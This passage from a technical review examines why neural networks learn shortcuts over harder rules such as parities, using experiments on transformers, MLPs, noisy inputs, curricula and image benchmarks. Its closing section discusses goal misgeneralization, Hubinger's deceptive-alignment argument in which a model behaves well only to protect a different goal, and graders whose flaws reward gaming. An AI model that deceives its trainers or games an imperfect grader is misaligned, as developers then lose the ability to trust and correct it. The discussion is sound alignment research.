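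On fresh data, the MLP's accuracy improved for all lengths of the weak features, while the transformer often did worse than it had with 8,000 examples. When the perfect feature was long, the transformer did not learn it from either the fresh data or the 8,000 examples.

The networks were better at choosing the more predictive feature when the 8-bit feature that is right 85% of the time had a single rival of 6 to 12 bits. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the better predictor in every setting, although the transformer needed more steps for larger training sets. When the training set was large, the transformer learned neither feature in 10,000 steps.

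The hierarchical data set was harder. It has five features of 4 to 12 bits. Longer features predict the label more accurately, and the longest is always right. No network came close to perfect accuracy on new examples. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached about 78%, close to what the 8-bit feature would give by itself. The best MLP overfitted and did far worse. With more data, the MLPs overtook the transformers, which never fitted the training set completely.

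### Is the architecture responsible?

The two networks differ in size and training as well as architecture. The transformer has about 35 times as many weights as the MLP, roughly 3.7 million compared with 0.1 million. It was trained with dropout, weight decay, limits on gradient size and a third of the MLP's learning rate. The MLP had no dropout or weight decay. Paren chose the networks' sizes so that both would succeed on some features and fail on others of similar length, and did not try to match them.

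Raising the transformer's learning rate to match the MLP's did not change the overall pattern, so the lower rate does not explain it. Having too few weights does not explain the transformer's trouble with fresh data either, because an MLP with only about 2,000 weights learned features of up to 18 bits, while a transformer with about 40,000 struggled with 8 bits.

Regularisation remains a plausible cause of the difference between the transformer and the MLP. Dropout and weight decay both discourage memorisation, which could help a network with noisy data, but they could also slow down the learning of a long parity. Paren reports this pattern on noisy features, where the transformer lost less accuracy than the MLP as predictivity fell, but more as the features got longer. Training the MLP with the transformer's regularisation would show how much of the difference is due to architecture.

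### Transformers and low sensitivity

Paren attributes both tendencies to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. Earlier comparisons with LSTMs support such a bias. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) drew random weights for both architectures and measured the sensitivity of the resulting functions on 20-bit strings. With weights drawn from a wide range, transformers were far more likely than LSTMs to compute functions with very low sensitivity. With commonly used initial weights, both had low sensitivity and the gap was smaller.

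The difference remained after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave both networks 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels and trained them until they fitted every label. Because the labels were random, they did not determine the correct output for any other string. The transformers consistently learned less sensitive functions.

Whether LSTMs or transformers learn a parity better depends on how many bits are relevant. When all 40 bits mattered, giving the parity a sensitivity of 40, LSTMs learned it easily and transformers struggled even to fit the training data. When only four of the 40 mattered, giving a sensitivity of 4, transformers learned the rule even with 5% to 20% of the training labels wrong, while LSTMs memorised the examples and stayed near chance on new ones.

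Bhattamishra and colleagues think the transformers probably solved the sparse parity by finding the relevant bits through a process like the one Barak and colleagues described for MLPs. They warn against concluding that low-sensitivity bias explains the success, and they do not know why LSTMs overfit. The transformers still memorised the data when there were only 1,000 examples, and failed to generalise well when five of 100 bits were relevant.

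Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain mathematically why transformers struggle with full parity. Attention averages over the whole string, so flipping one of n bits typically changes the average by only about 1/n. To let every bit reverse the answer, the network has to magnify these tiny differences. Layer normalisation, which divides a token's activity by its standard deviation, can do this when the standard deviation is very small, but small changes in the weights then also have large effects. Hahn and Rofin prove that for long strings, transformers computing full parity are isolated, in that small changes to their weights can produce much less sensitive functions. Their result does not predict this difficulty for parity over a fixed number of bits.

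A later theorem is broader but less informative about short inputs. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parities have no such strings, and neither does the function that copies the first bit. Yet in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned to copy one bit out of several hundred.

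The theorem's minimum number of such strings is n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5), where D is the number of values per token and L is the number of layers. For Paren's transformer, this is about n⁴⁸, which exceeds the total number of n-bit strings until n reaches about 420, so the theorem cannot apply to that network at the lengths in these experiments. The theorem also concerns starting weights rather than training, although Kövér and colleagues observed that the bias persisted in trained transformers.

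Sensitivity may not be the best measure of simplicity. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* that sensitivity distinguishes transformers from other architectures on several types of data. But Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* that average sensitivity does not explain why the output of modern language models tends to depend on only a few parts of the input. They propose measuring how stable a model's output is when noise affects many parts of the input at once.

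### Why parity survives flipped bits

Peters and colleagues tested how this bias affects learning when the labels come from clean strings but each input bit flips with probability p. For a parity of four bits out of 20, they gave each network 5,000 noisy examples and trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each noise level. Without noise, both architectures learned the parity in a similar share of runs. With noise, some transformers still learned it, but almost no LSTMs did. The transformers were also better at learning the majority of three or five bits. At moderate noise levels, the median transformer beat the best of the 300 LSTMs.

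Parity has an advantage here that most functions lack. Suppose five bits are relevant and p = 0.2. Given a noisy string, the clean string differs from it by:

| Flipped relevant bits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 32.8% | 41.0% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Parity of the clean string | Same | Opposite | Same | Opposite | Same | Opposite |

A single flip is the most likely outcome, and it reverses the parity. But two flips cancel out, so the parity of the noisy string is still right 53.9% of the time. In general, for k relevant bits, the probability of an even number of flips is

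½ (1 + (1 − 2p)^k)

If p is below one half, the parity of the noisy bits is correct with probability above one half, and this probability is the same for every string. The parity of the noisy bits is therefore always the best prediction, even though it may be only slightly better than guessing.

Under other rules, noise can make the wrong label more likely than the correct one. Suppose a string has label 1, its five neighbours (the strings that differ from it in one relevant bit) all have label 0, and half of the more distant strings have label 1. When this string appears in the noisy data, its label is 1 with probability 32.8% plus half of the remaining 26.2%, or about 46%, so the best prediction is 0 even though the rule gives 1.

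Noise thus smooths out isolated labels, which lowers the sensitivity of the best predictor. For a random function of n bits, the average sensitivity is n/2. Peters and colleagues prove that for large n, the best predictor on noisy inputs has an average sensitivity of about

(n/π) arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

This equals 0.43n at p = 0.1, 0.34n at p = 0.2 and 0.24n at p = 0.3. It is an average, and a few functions show the opposite effect. In their experiments on functions of five to eight bits, the true rule usually remained the best predictor when p was below about 0.1.

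Transformers trained on random functions tended to do worse on clean inputs when the best predictor was much less sensitive than the true rule. This does not prove that their simplicity bias caused the errors, because in those cases the best predictor was usually also more accurate than the true rule on the noisy data, so training would have favored it even without that bias.

### The trap

Peters and colleagues designed their trap task to separate the two causes. Its rule has eight relevant bits, the label is 1 if exactly three or four of them are 1, and p is 0.2. From this definition, one can calculate that the best predictor on noisy inputs answers 1 when two, three or four of the bits are 1:

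| | True rule: three or four 1s | Simpler function: two to four 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy inputs | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy on clean inputs | 100% | 89.1% |
| Sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.6 |

The two functions differ only on strings with two 1s. These strings have six 0s and two 1s, so flips are more likely to have removed 1s than to have added them. As a result, 51.8% of the noisy strings with two 1s come from clean strings with three or four 1s.

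The transformers moved towards the simpler function, although the noisy data only slightly favor it over the other. In 10,000 training examples, the two functions disagree on about 1,090, and the simpler one gets about 39 more of these right than the other on average, with a typical random variation of 33. A preference for low sensitivity could therefore easily determine which function the transformers learn. The experiment doesn't completely isolate that preference, because the simpler function is also slightly more accurate.

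A change to the loss function freed the transformers from the trap. Peters and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the network's estimated sensitivity from the loss:

new loss = prediction loss − λ × sensitivity

Since training minimises the loss, the minus sign rewards sensitive functions. The paper describes the term inconsistently. The method section describes a penalty on low sensitivity, which matches the formula, but the abstract describes the term as "penalizing high-sensitivity solutions", including in the version Peters and colleagues published at a 2026 conference. Penalising high sensitivity would push the network further towards the simpler function.

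The reward worked only in a narrow range around λ = 1. No tested value of λ enabled the transformers to learn another rule, for which the noise favours a simpler function more strongly. Under this rule, the label is 1 if at least two of four relevant bits are 1. With p = 0.32, answering 1 whenever any of the four bits is 1 is about two percentage points more accurate on noisy inputs than the true rule. The method therefore demonstrates that simplicity bias matters in the trap task, but it is not a general remedy for noisy inputs.

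### When should more data favour the hard rule?

A theory based on data compression predicts how much data it takes for a network to abandon a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to sending someone the labels of a data set in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule and then corrects its errors. For N examples, the total cost is

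L + N × c

where L is the cost of describing the rule and c is the average cost per example of encoding the labels with its help. A shortcut has a small L but a larger c. The hard rule has a large L but a smaller c, so it becomes the cheaper option once N exceeds

N* = (L_rule − L_shortcut) / (c_shortcut − c_rule)

Suppose the shortcut has an agreement rate of r = 0.9 and takes almost no bits to describe. Encoding the labels then takes 0.47 bits per example with the shortcut and none with the hard rule, once the rule itself has been described in L_rule bits. The switch from shortcut to rule should therefore come at about L_rule/0.47 examples. Specifying which eight of 16 input bits are relevant takes only 14 bits, which would put the switch at about 30 examples. No network in these studies learns such a parity from so few examples.

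Marty and colleagues instead measure the rule's complexity by how hard it is for a particular network to learn. They train the network on more and more examples of that feature alone and add up how much worse its predictions on new examples are than those of the fully trained network. If a network predicts at chance until it has seen 5,000 examples and then predicts the parity correctly, each of those examples adds one bit, for a total of 5,000 bits. The switch would then come at about 10,700 examples. This makes the theory far more realistic, but the theory can't explain why a rule is hard to learn, because it takes that difficulty as an input.

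Experiments testing the theory used small MLPs and images of coloured digits. The label indicated whether the digit was at least 5, and in one experiment the colour matched the label 75% of the time. With little data, the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to the shape of the digit. When colour was less predictive, they switched with less data, as the theory implies. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The observed switches were gradual, whereas the theory predicts sudden ones.

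More data can also make a network stop using a feature its designers want it to use. In another experiment, 15% of the labels were wrong, so the shape of the digit predicted the label only 85% of the time. The images came from two equally common groups, in which the same colour indicated opposite labels, and a pattern at the edge of each image identified its group. Colour and group together determined the label exactly, as an XOR, but a network had to memorise 50 random patterns per group to tell the groups apart. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate amounts of data and on the patterns and colour when they had more. That solution would fail on new images with other patterns or colours.

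Some of Paren's results fit this account. The MLP learned longer parities as the training set grew, and so did the transformer when the number of steps grew in proportion. With two features and at least 80,000 examples, both models used the more predictive feature. The theory also explains why more data would not help in Peters and colleagues' trap task when the inputs are noisy. The simpler function has a shorter description and makes fewer errors on the noisy data, so the true rule has no advantage at any dataset size.

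The transformer's failure when trained on fresh data does not fit the theory. With unlimited examples, the network should eventually favor even a very complex rule, yet after 10,000 steps it had not learned a 12-bit parity that it could learn from 8,000 examples. The theory predicts which solution the network should favor, but not whether training will find it in the available time.

Marty and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training each network until it went three passes through the data without a noticeable improvement. That criterion is reasonable for coloured digits, but on a parity task it could end training during the long flat stretch before the network's accuracy starts to rise.

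## Which changes to training favour the hard rule?

A change to training can make the hard rule easier to learn, or it can make a network rely on a rule that its hidden layers already encode. Retraining the last layer does only the latter, so it is cheap but useless if the network hasn't learned the rule. Most other remedies affect what the network learns, and they differ in how much the researcher has to know or control:

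| Change to training | What it requires | How it favours the rule | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the last layer | A small balanced data set | The network relies on a rule it already encodes | Parities, staircases and images with a shortcut |
| Give more weight to an early network's mistakes | No labels for the shortcut, but usually balanced data for tuning | Easier to learn, if the mistakes are the conflicting examples | Parities, staircases and images with a shortcut |
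| Show easy examples first | Control over the order of the data, and sometimes over its distribution | Easier to learn | Parities without a shortcut |
| Supervise intermediate steps | Knowledge of the relevant bits | Easier to learn | Parities without a shortcut |
| Learn a new activation function | Validation data in which the shortcut is useless | Easier to learn | Images with a shortcut, modular arithmetic |
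| Use the Muon optimiser | Nothing, but the benefit depends on the shortcut | Easier to learn if the shortcut is strong | Images with a shortcut |

### Retraining the last layer

To retrain the last layer, researchers keep a trained network's hidden layers fixed and fit a new output layer, usually on balanced data (r = 0.5). Since largely separate hidden units compute the shortcut and the rule, the new layer can ignore the shortcut units without losing the rule. Qiu and colleagues measured the average size of the output weights on each kind of unit:

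| | Parity: rule units | Parity: shortcut units | Staircase: rule units | Staircase: shortcut units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Retrained on the original data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Retraining on balanced data reduced the weights on the shortcut units almost to zero. The weights on the rule units shrank too, probably because the retraining penalised large weights. Retraining therefore favoured the rule only by weakening the shortcut.

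Whether this changes any answers depends on which feature was dominant before. Suppose again that the network's output is γ꜀ times the rule plus γₛ times the shortcut, so that the larger of the two decides every conflicting example. If γₛ has the value that minimises the loss at agreement rate r, it is larger than γ꜀ as long as

γ꜀ < ½ log( (3r − 1) / (1 − r) )

This limit is 0.35 at r = 0.6, 1.4 at r = 0.9 and 2.6 at r = 0.99. Below it, the network gets every conflicting example wrong even though it computes the rule, and removing the shortcut corrects them all. Above it, every answer is already right and retraining only changes the network's confidence. Retraining should therefore help most when the shortcut is strong and the network has only recently begun to learn the rule. This fits Qiu and colleagues' observation that the improvement was largest early in training. They also needed few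 conflicting examples, as the first ones added to the retraining data had the largest effect.

Retraining on the original data with a heavy L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights, also helped, even though the shortcut is still right 90% of the time in that data. One possible explanation comes from an idealised case in which the hidden layer represents both features equally strongly and the output layer starts by using only the rule. A small weight on the shortcut then reduces the loss by only 2r − 1 times as much as the same increase in the rule's weight. The rule's weight stops growing when a further increase would add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. At that point the same is true of any weight on the shortcut, so the penalty removes the shortcut completely at any r below 1.

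The calculation no longer holds if the hidden layer represents the shortcut more than 1/(2r − 1) times as strongly as the rule (1.25 times at r = 0.9). Lampinen and colleagues found that easy features often dominate hidden activity by a larger factor than this. That could be why the weights on the shortcut units fell only to 0.16 in the parity task.

### Treating early mistakes as conflicting examples

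Just Train Twice (JTT) and SPARE are designed for data in which the shortcut is not labelled. Both train a first network briefly and use it to guess which training examples are conflicting. JTT then trains a second network with more weight on the examples that the first one got wrong. SPARE clusters the examples by the first network's outputs and gives more weight to the smaller clusters. If the guesses are right, the second network trains on data with a lower effective agreement rate, which should make the rule easier to learn.

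On the parity task, guesses about which examples conflict with the shortcut can be almost perfect, because a first network that follows only the shortcut gets exactly those examples wrong. At r = 0.9, giving each mistake nine times the normal weight makes the conflicting examples count as much in total as the rest. This removes the 2.8-fold slowdown that a learned shortcut would otherwise cause.

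On staircase tasks, the network learns the shortcut and the rule at the same time, so the examples it gets wrong are never exactly the conflicting ones. Out of 1,000 training examples at r = 0.9, it might get 60 of the 100 conflicting ones wrong, but also 90 of the 900 agreeing ones. Qiu and colleagues measure how well the misclassified examples match the conflicting ones with the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both groups divided by the number in at least one of them. Here it would be 60/190, or 0.32.

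In their experiments, both methods identified the conflicting examples well on the parity task. They did much worse on a harder staircase task with a 10-bit shortcut, a 14-bit rule and 60,000 fixed training examples, where the score stayed below 0.5 however long the first network trained. A second network trained using the best guess from any stopping point reached a worst-group accuracy of only 42%, no better than before. The result was similar for images that combined a cat or dog (the rule) with a truck or car (the shortcut), where worst-group accuracy was 53%.

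A low Jaccard score doesn't fully explain this failure. In the example with 150 mistakes, giving each of them nine times the weight would still lower the effective agreement rate from 0.9 to 0.74. The weighting may also damage the staircase. Early in training, a network may rely on the rule's first bit, which matches the label in about 60% of examples, so its mistakes are the other 40%. If the second network is trained with more than about 1.5 times the normal weight on these mistakes, the first bit is wrong more often than right in the weighted data, and the rule loses the step that makes it learnable. This would fit Qiu and colleagues' observation that some of these methods harmed the learning of the rule. Retraining the last layer on balanced data gave a higher correlation with the rule than any of these methods on both the staircase task (0.62) and the image task (0.55).

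To use these methods, researchers also have to decide when to stop training the first network, how many examples to select and how much weight to give them. According to Qiu and colleagues, researchers usually tune these choices on a balanced validation set, which they can build only if they know the shortcut. Even perfect guesses would not help every network, since Chou and Hoang's two-layer transformers learned the rule less often at r = 0.5 than at r = 0.9.

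### Showing easy examples first

Researchers can order the training data as a *curriculum*, which starts with easier examples. For parity in ±1 notation, strings with very few −1s are easy. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) trained an MLP with 100 hidden units on the parity of 20 bits out of 100. In the first phase, each bit was +1 with probability 39/40, so a string contained two or three −1s on average.

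In such strings, a single relevant bit helps predict the label. If a relevant bit is −1, the label is −1 whenever the number of −1s among the other 19 relevant bits is even. That number is usually zero, and the label is −1 in 69% of cases. If an irrelevant bit is −1, the label is −1 in only 32% of cases. On uniformly random strings, both figures would be 50%. The network can therefore find the relevant bits one at a time instead of searching for all 20 together.

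The first phase doesn't teach the network to compute the parity of uniformly random strings, in which about half the bits are −1. The network's error on these strings stayed at 50% throughout this phase, then fell quickly to zero once the training data became uniform. Training took 16,000 epochs in total, whereas without the curriculum the network had learned nothing after 25,000.

Cornacchia and Mossel also prove that, with a two-phase curriculum and a loss function chosen to suit the proof, a network can learn a parity of k out of d bits in about d³k⁸ computations, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ordinary gradient methods on uniform strings, the exponent of d grows with k.

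A curriculum can also fail to help a network learn. Cornacchia and Mossel describe tasks in which the label is the parity of one set of bits for strings with few +1s and the parity of entirely different bits for all other strings. If the first phase contains only strings of the first kind, the network learns which bits matter for those and has to start again when the data change. They prove that no curriculum with a fixed number of phases can efficiently teach every task of this kind.

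Their method requires labelled strings from distributions of the researcher's choice, which are rarely available outside artificial tasks. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) removes this requirement. It starts from a single data set in which a small share ρ of the strings have few −1s and the rest are uniformly random. One can sort the strings by counting their −1s, without knowing the rule. If the network trains on the few easy strings first, it learns which bits are relevant, whereas in a shuffled batch these strings have almost no influence on the gradient.

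Abbe and colleagues prove that training on the easy strings first takes about d steps. If ρ is about 1/d⁴ and the parity has at least six bits, training in random order takes at least about d² steps. The second result assumes a little noise in the gradients and batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples. For d = 100, that is 10¹⁶ examples per batch, so the proof has little bearing on practical training. They report that the curriculum also helped in their experiments, which covered a broader range of settings.

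Neither study includes a shortcut, so neither tests whether easy strings would also reduce a shortcut's head start in a real network. A calculation suggests that they could. It uses a 4-bit shortcut, a 10-bit rule and r = 0.9, and draws both agreeing and conflicting examples from strings in which each bit is +1 with probability 39/40. The covariance with the label, which measures how much a bit and the label vary together, is 0.033 for each of the rule's bits and 0.018 for each of the shortcut's. On uniform strings, the shortcut's gradient is initially about 16 times as large as the rule's.

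### Supervising intermediate steps

A long parity becomes a series of very short ones if the network also learns to give intermediate answers. Suppose eight of 16 input bits are relevant, and their values are 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0. The network can combine them in pairs:

| Level | Values to combine | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1 |
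| 3 | (1, 1) | 0 |

The final answer is 0, which is correct because four of the eight bits are 1. Each of the seven answers is an XOR of two values that are already available. To learn the parity directly, a network has to find the right subset among 12,870. With the intermediate answers as training targets, it has to find seven pairs, each among 120 to 231 candidates, or 1,211 candidates in total. For 32 relevant bits out of 64, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets but only 96,751 candidate pairs.

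Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, study this method in a one-layer transformer that writes a series of intermediate answers (a *chain of thought*). They designed the network to compute two-bit parities. In ±1 notation, the average of two bits is 0 if they differ and ±1 if they are equal, and a fixed function turns 0 into −1 and ±1 into +1. During training, the attention layer therefore only has to learn which two positions to average.

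They prove that for long strings of d bits, a single gradient step is enough with slightly more than d² examples. This requires *teacher forcing*, which means that during training the network receives the correct earlier answers as input instead of its own. They also tested the method with a small learning rate on 100,000 strings of 64 bits:

| Training method | 8 relevant bits | 16 relevant bits | 32 relevant bits |
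|---|---|---|---|
| Final label only | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Intermediate targets, using the network's own earlier answers | Learns | Fails | Fails |
| Intermediate targets with teacher forcing | Learns | Learns | Learns |
| Intermediate targets with a consistency filter | Learns | Learns | Learns |

Without teacher forcing, errors accumulate because every wrong intermediate answer reverses the final one. If each of the seven answers in the 8-bit example were independently wrong 10% of the time, the final answer would be right only 60% of the time. With 32 relevant bits and 31 answers, it would be right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. The consistency filter avoids this by setting later answers to zero until the earlier levels produce useful ones, so the network learns one level at a time.

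Supplying intermediate answers gives the network more help than any other method here. Whoever supplies them must already know which bits are relevant and how to pair them, but the network does not have to encode any part of the rule beforehand.

Kim and Suzuki's data contain no shortcut, but intermediate targets should also protect against a shortcut that uses separate bits. Such a shortcut matches the final label 90% of the time but has zero correlation with the intermediate answers, so it doesn't help with six of the seven targets. For the last target, the rule is only an XOR of two answers that are already available, which makes it easier to learn than a 4-bit shortcut but still harder than a one-bit shortcut.

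In other studies, the extra help is temporary. In *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training*, a 2025 paper on fine-tuning transformers, learning parity took about 200 examples when the chains gradually became longer or the hints gradually disappeared, compared with about a million without a curriculum. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a chain of three-bit parities and reveals part of the solution. If one of the three bits is the previous answer and the network already has it, the network only has to learn a two-bit parity. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) starts with a full set of intermediate answers and shortens it in stages, aiming for a network that gives the final answer directly. This network also has part of the solution built in, because one of its activation functions computes whether a whole number is odd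 or even.

### Changing the activation function or the optimiser

Changing the activation function, the nonlinear step in each hidden unit, can affect which functions a network tends to learn, as can Peters and colleagues' reward for sensitive functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to learn an activation function for a particular task. An inner loop trains a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusts that function to improve accuracy on validation data. The function is made of straight lines joining about 50 adjustable points, so it can take almost any shape.

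To test this on shortcuts, they combined a handwritten digit and a small photograph in each image. In training, both indicated which of ten classes was correct (r = 1). An MLP with ReLU units relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy was at chance when only the photograph was informative. With an activation function optimised for the photographs, the network used them much more. It still did worse than a network trained on data where only the photographs were informative, and with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits.

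The learned activation function made the harder feature easier to learn, but it didn't remove the preference for the simpler one. To find this function, the researchers needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the class. In practice, this means knowing the shortcut and having data without it, which would also be enough to retrain the last layer.

Teney and colleagues tested addition modulo 27, a task related to parity, though their main experiments did not include parity itself. A network with a learned activation function reached high accuracy on new examples about ten times as fast as one with ReLU units. The functions learned for this task looked like sine waves, which should also suit parity, since a sum alternates between odd and even as it increases. However, some of these networks later became less accurate on new examples, while ReLU networks that had learned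 the task stayed accurate.

Another approach is to train networks to learn a wider range of features. Yunis (2026) reports in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that this overcame shortcuts in simple settings, without special assumptions about the task or architecture. In language modelling, groups of networks trained this way did no better than groups that differed only by chance.

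The optimiser also affects which feature a network learns first. SGD learns features with stronger gradients sooner. Muon, a newer optimiser, splits each update of a weight matrix into independent directions and makes them all the same size. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns features one after another, from strongest to weakest, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate.

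Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested how this affects shortcut learning by adding a single pixel to images of handwritten digits. In training, the pixel's position always matched the digit, so r was again 1. They then measured the highest accuracy that each network reached during training on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better, because the digit was the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the shortcut first and Muon did better. This comparison assumes that training stops at the best moment for each optimiser, which one can find only by testing on images without the shortcut.

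Learning all the features at once can make a network generalise worse when the features belong to a common rule. Dragutinović and colleagues trained transformers to continue sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The network trained with SGD could also continue sequences with steps of −2, which were not in its training data, but the one trained with Muon did poorly on them.

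Neither experiment involves parity. Judging by the bright-pixel results, Muon should help a network learn an XOR despite a one-bit shortcut, since the shortcut has a much larger gradient. For longer parities, though, the rule's gradient can be smaller than the random variation between batches, and Muon would enlarge that noise along with the signal. Kou and colleagues address the same problem in sign SGD with a threshold for small gradient entries.

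## What do these tasks show about larger models?

Some of the parity findings hold for image networks with millions of weights, but pretraining weakens these effects considerably. Nobody has shown that they hold for the goals of large language models. Researchers can still use the same method on language models, making two rules disagree to see which one a model follows.

### The same measurements on images

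Qiu and colleagues repeated their measurements on Waterbirds, on coloured digits and on paired images. Each paired image joins a picture of a truck or a car, which determines the label, to a second picture that contains the shortcut. The paired images used three shortcuts of increasing difficulty: telling 0s from 1s, 7s from 9s, and dresses from coats. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. For Waterbirds and the paired images, they trained a ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, starting either from random weights or from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

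When networks started from random weights, the paired images gave much the same result as the Boolean tasks, with easier shortcuts and higher agreement rates doing more damage to learning. Because there were only 10,000 truck and car images, the damage lowered final accuracy and did not just delay learning. Pretrained networks were hardly affected by the shortcut's difficulty or the agreement rate, and their answers followed the shortcut only weakly throughout training. On Waterbirds, networks that started from random weights did not learn to recognise the birds at all.

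| Finding in the Boolean tasks | Result on images |
|---|---|
| Easier and more predictive shortcuts do more harm | Holds for paired images with random starting weights, but hardly with pretrained ones |
| The network learns the shortcut first and the rule later | Holds only where the shortcut is much easier than the rule |
| Separate units compute the shortcut and the rule | Unclear, because the overlap is about what chance would produce |
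| The shortcut stays readable in the hidden layers | Holds, but pretraining may have put it there |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data helps | Holds, even for a difficult shortcut |

When the shortcut is not much easier than the rule, it still does harm, but the network no longer has a distinct period of following it. The harder paired images, with cats and dogs as the rule and trucks and cars as the shortcut, show this. Converted to accuracy on balanced data, Qiu and colleagues' results are 85% for a network trained at r = 0.5 and 69% for one trained at r = 0.95. Retraining the last layer raised the 69% to about 78%, recovering slightly more than half of the loss.

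The evidence for separate units is no better on the other image sets than on Waterbirds. On paired images, 86 units mattered for the rule and 81 for the shortcut, with 5 in common. Two random sets of those sizes, drawn from the 2,048 units in a ResNet-50's last layer, would share about 3. Removing the 5 shared units barely changed how well either feature could be decoded, but a small effect is expected when more than 75 units remain for each feature.

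The results are least clear on datasets that were not built to study shortcuts. Qiu and colleagues also looked at celebrity faces, online comments and pairs of sentences, and found varied learning curves that they could not fully explain. In text, the shortcut and the rule often depend on the same words, so deleting a negative word to remove a shortcut can also change what the sentence means. People also sometimes disagree about the correct label.

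### What the small tasks leave out

Pretraining is probably the most important thing these tasks leave out. In a parity task, the rule starts with almost no signal, so the network can learn the shortcut before it finds the relevant bits. A pretrained image network, by contrast, can often tell trucks from cars before it is trained on a new task that depends on the difference.

Suppose a network encodes both features equally strongly and training adjusts only its output layer. The first gradients for the rule's weight and the shortcut's weight are then in the ratio 1 to 2r − 1, or 1 to 0.9 at r = 0.95. The rule's weight grows faster and stays larger, so the network classifies every conflicting example correctly throughout training. This would explain why pretrained networks resisted the shortcut. But if the shortcut's activity were only about 6% stronger than the rule's, the shortcut would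 have more influence on the output at first, and Lampinen and colleagues found much larger imbalances.

Networks also learn parity more suddenly than most natural features, because learning part of a natural feature usually improves predictions. Staircase functions share this property, and on them the network learns the shortcut and the rule together. The factor 4r(1 − r) assumes that the network finishes learning one before it starts on the other, so there is little reason to expect a slowdown of exactly 2.8 times in a large model trained at r = 0.9.

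The inputs are also unusual, since real features are rarely independent. The shortcut and the rule usually use separate bits, and Chou and Hoang's results suggest that the outcome can reverse when they share bits. Network size also matters, but it is hard to say in which direction. An MLP with 20 inputs and 100 hidden units has about 2,200 weights. A larger network has more room to learn both the shortcut and the rule, but also more room to memorise exceptions.

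### Intended goals and easier proxies

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, worry that a system can also learn a shortcut in place of such a goal. Their standard example comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. An agent in a video game was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues and, separately, Rohin Shah and colleagues described such cases as *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

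In the terms used for parity, the coin and the end of the level had an agreement rate of 1, so which goal the agent learned depended on which was easier to learn. Brown and Young (2026) studied this more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using over 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 new environments. They found that salient features drive how agents generalise, much as availability does in image networks.

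Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, extended this reasoning to advanced AI in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A model that behaves perfectly in training may have the intended goal, or it may have a different goal and behave well because it expects this to protect that goal until training ends. Both models fit the training data, so which one training produces depends on its *inductive biases*, or tendencies to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. Hubinger argued that a bias towards simplicity favours the deceptive model, because the intended goal is complicated, while almost any simple goal would motivate the same good behaviour. A bias towards fast computation would favour the non-deceptive model, because deception takes extra reasoning.

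In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones.

Parity experiments support one step in the argument. When two rules fit all the training data, networks tend to settle on one for reasons unrelated to what the designers wanted, and it is often the easier one. But the experiments cannot show that the deceptive goal is the easier one. Researchers can count the bits in a parity but have no comparable count for "be honest" or "appear honest until training ends", and measures of simplicity disagree even about a majority vote. A goal is also more than a fixed function of the input, since a model has to plan and act on the goal.

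Another difference is that in the parity tasks, the hard rule determines every label, so each conflicting example is evidence for it. In RL, a *grader*, often an automated program, scores the model's output to set the reward. Suppose the grader scores 98% of tasks the way the developers intended. A model that always does what the developers intended earns full reward on those tasks, while a model that always does what the grader rewards earns it on every task. Doing what the grader rewards is then the rule that fits every example, and the intended goal is the imperfect predictor. More training on the same rewards would therefore favour doing what the grader rewards over doing what the developers intended.

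### Making two rules disagree in a language model

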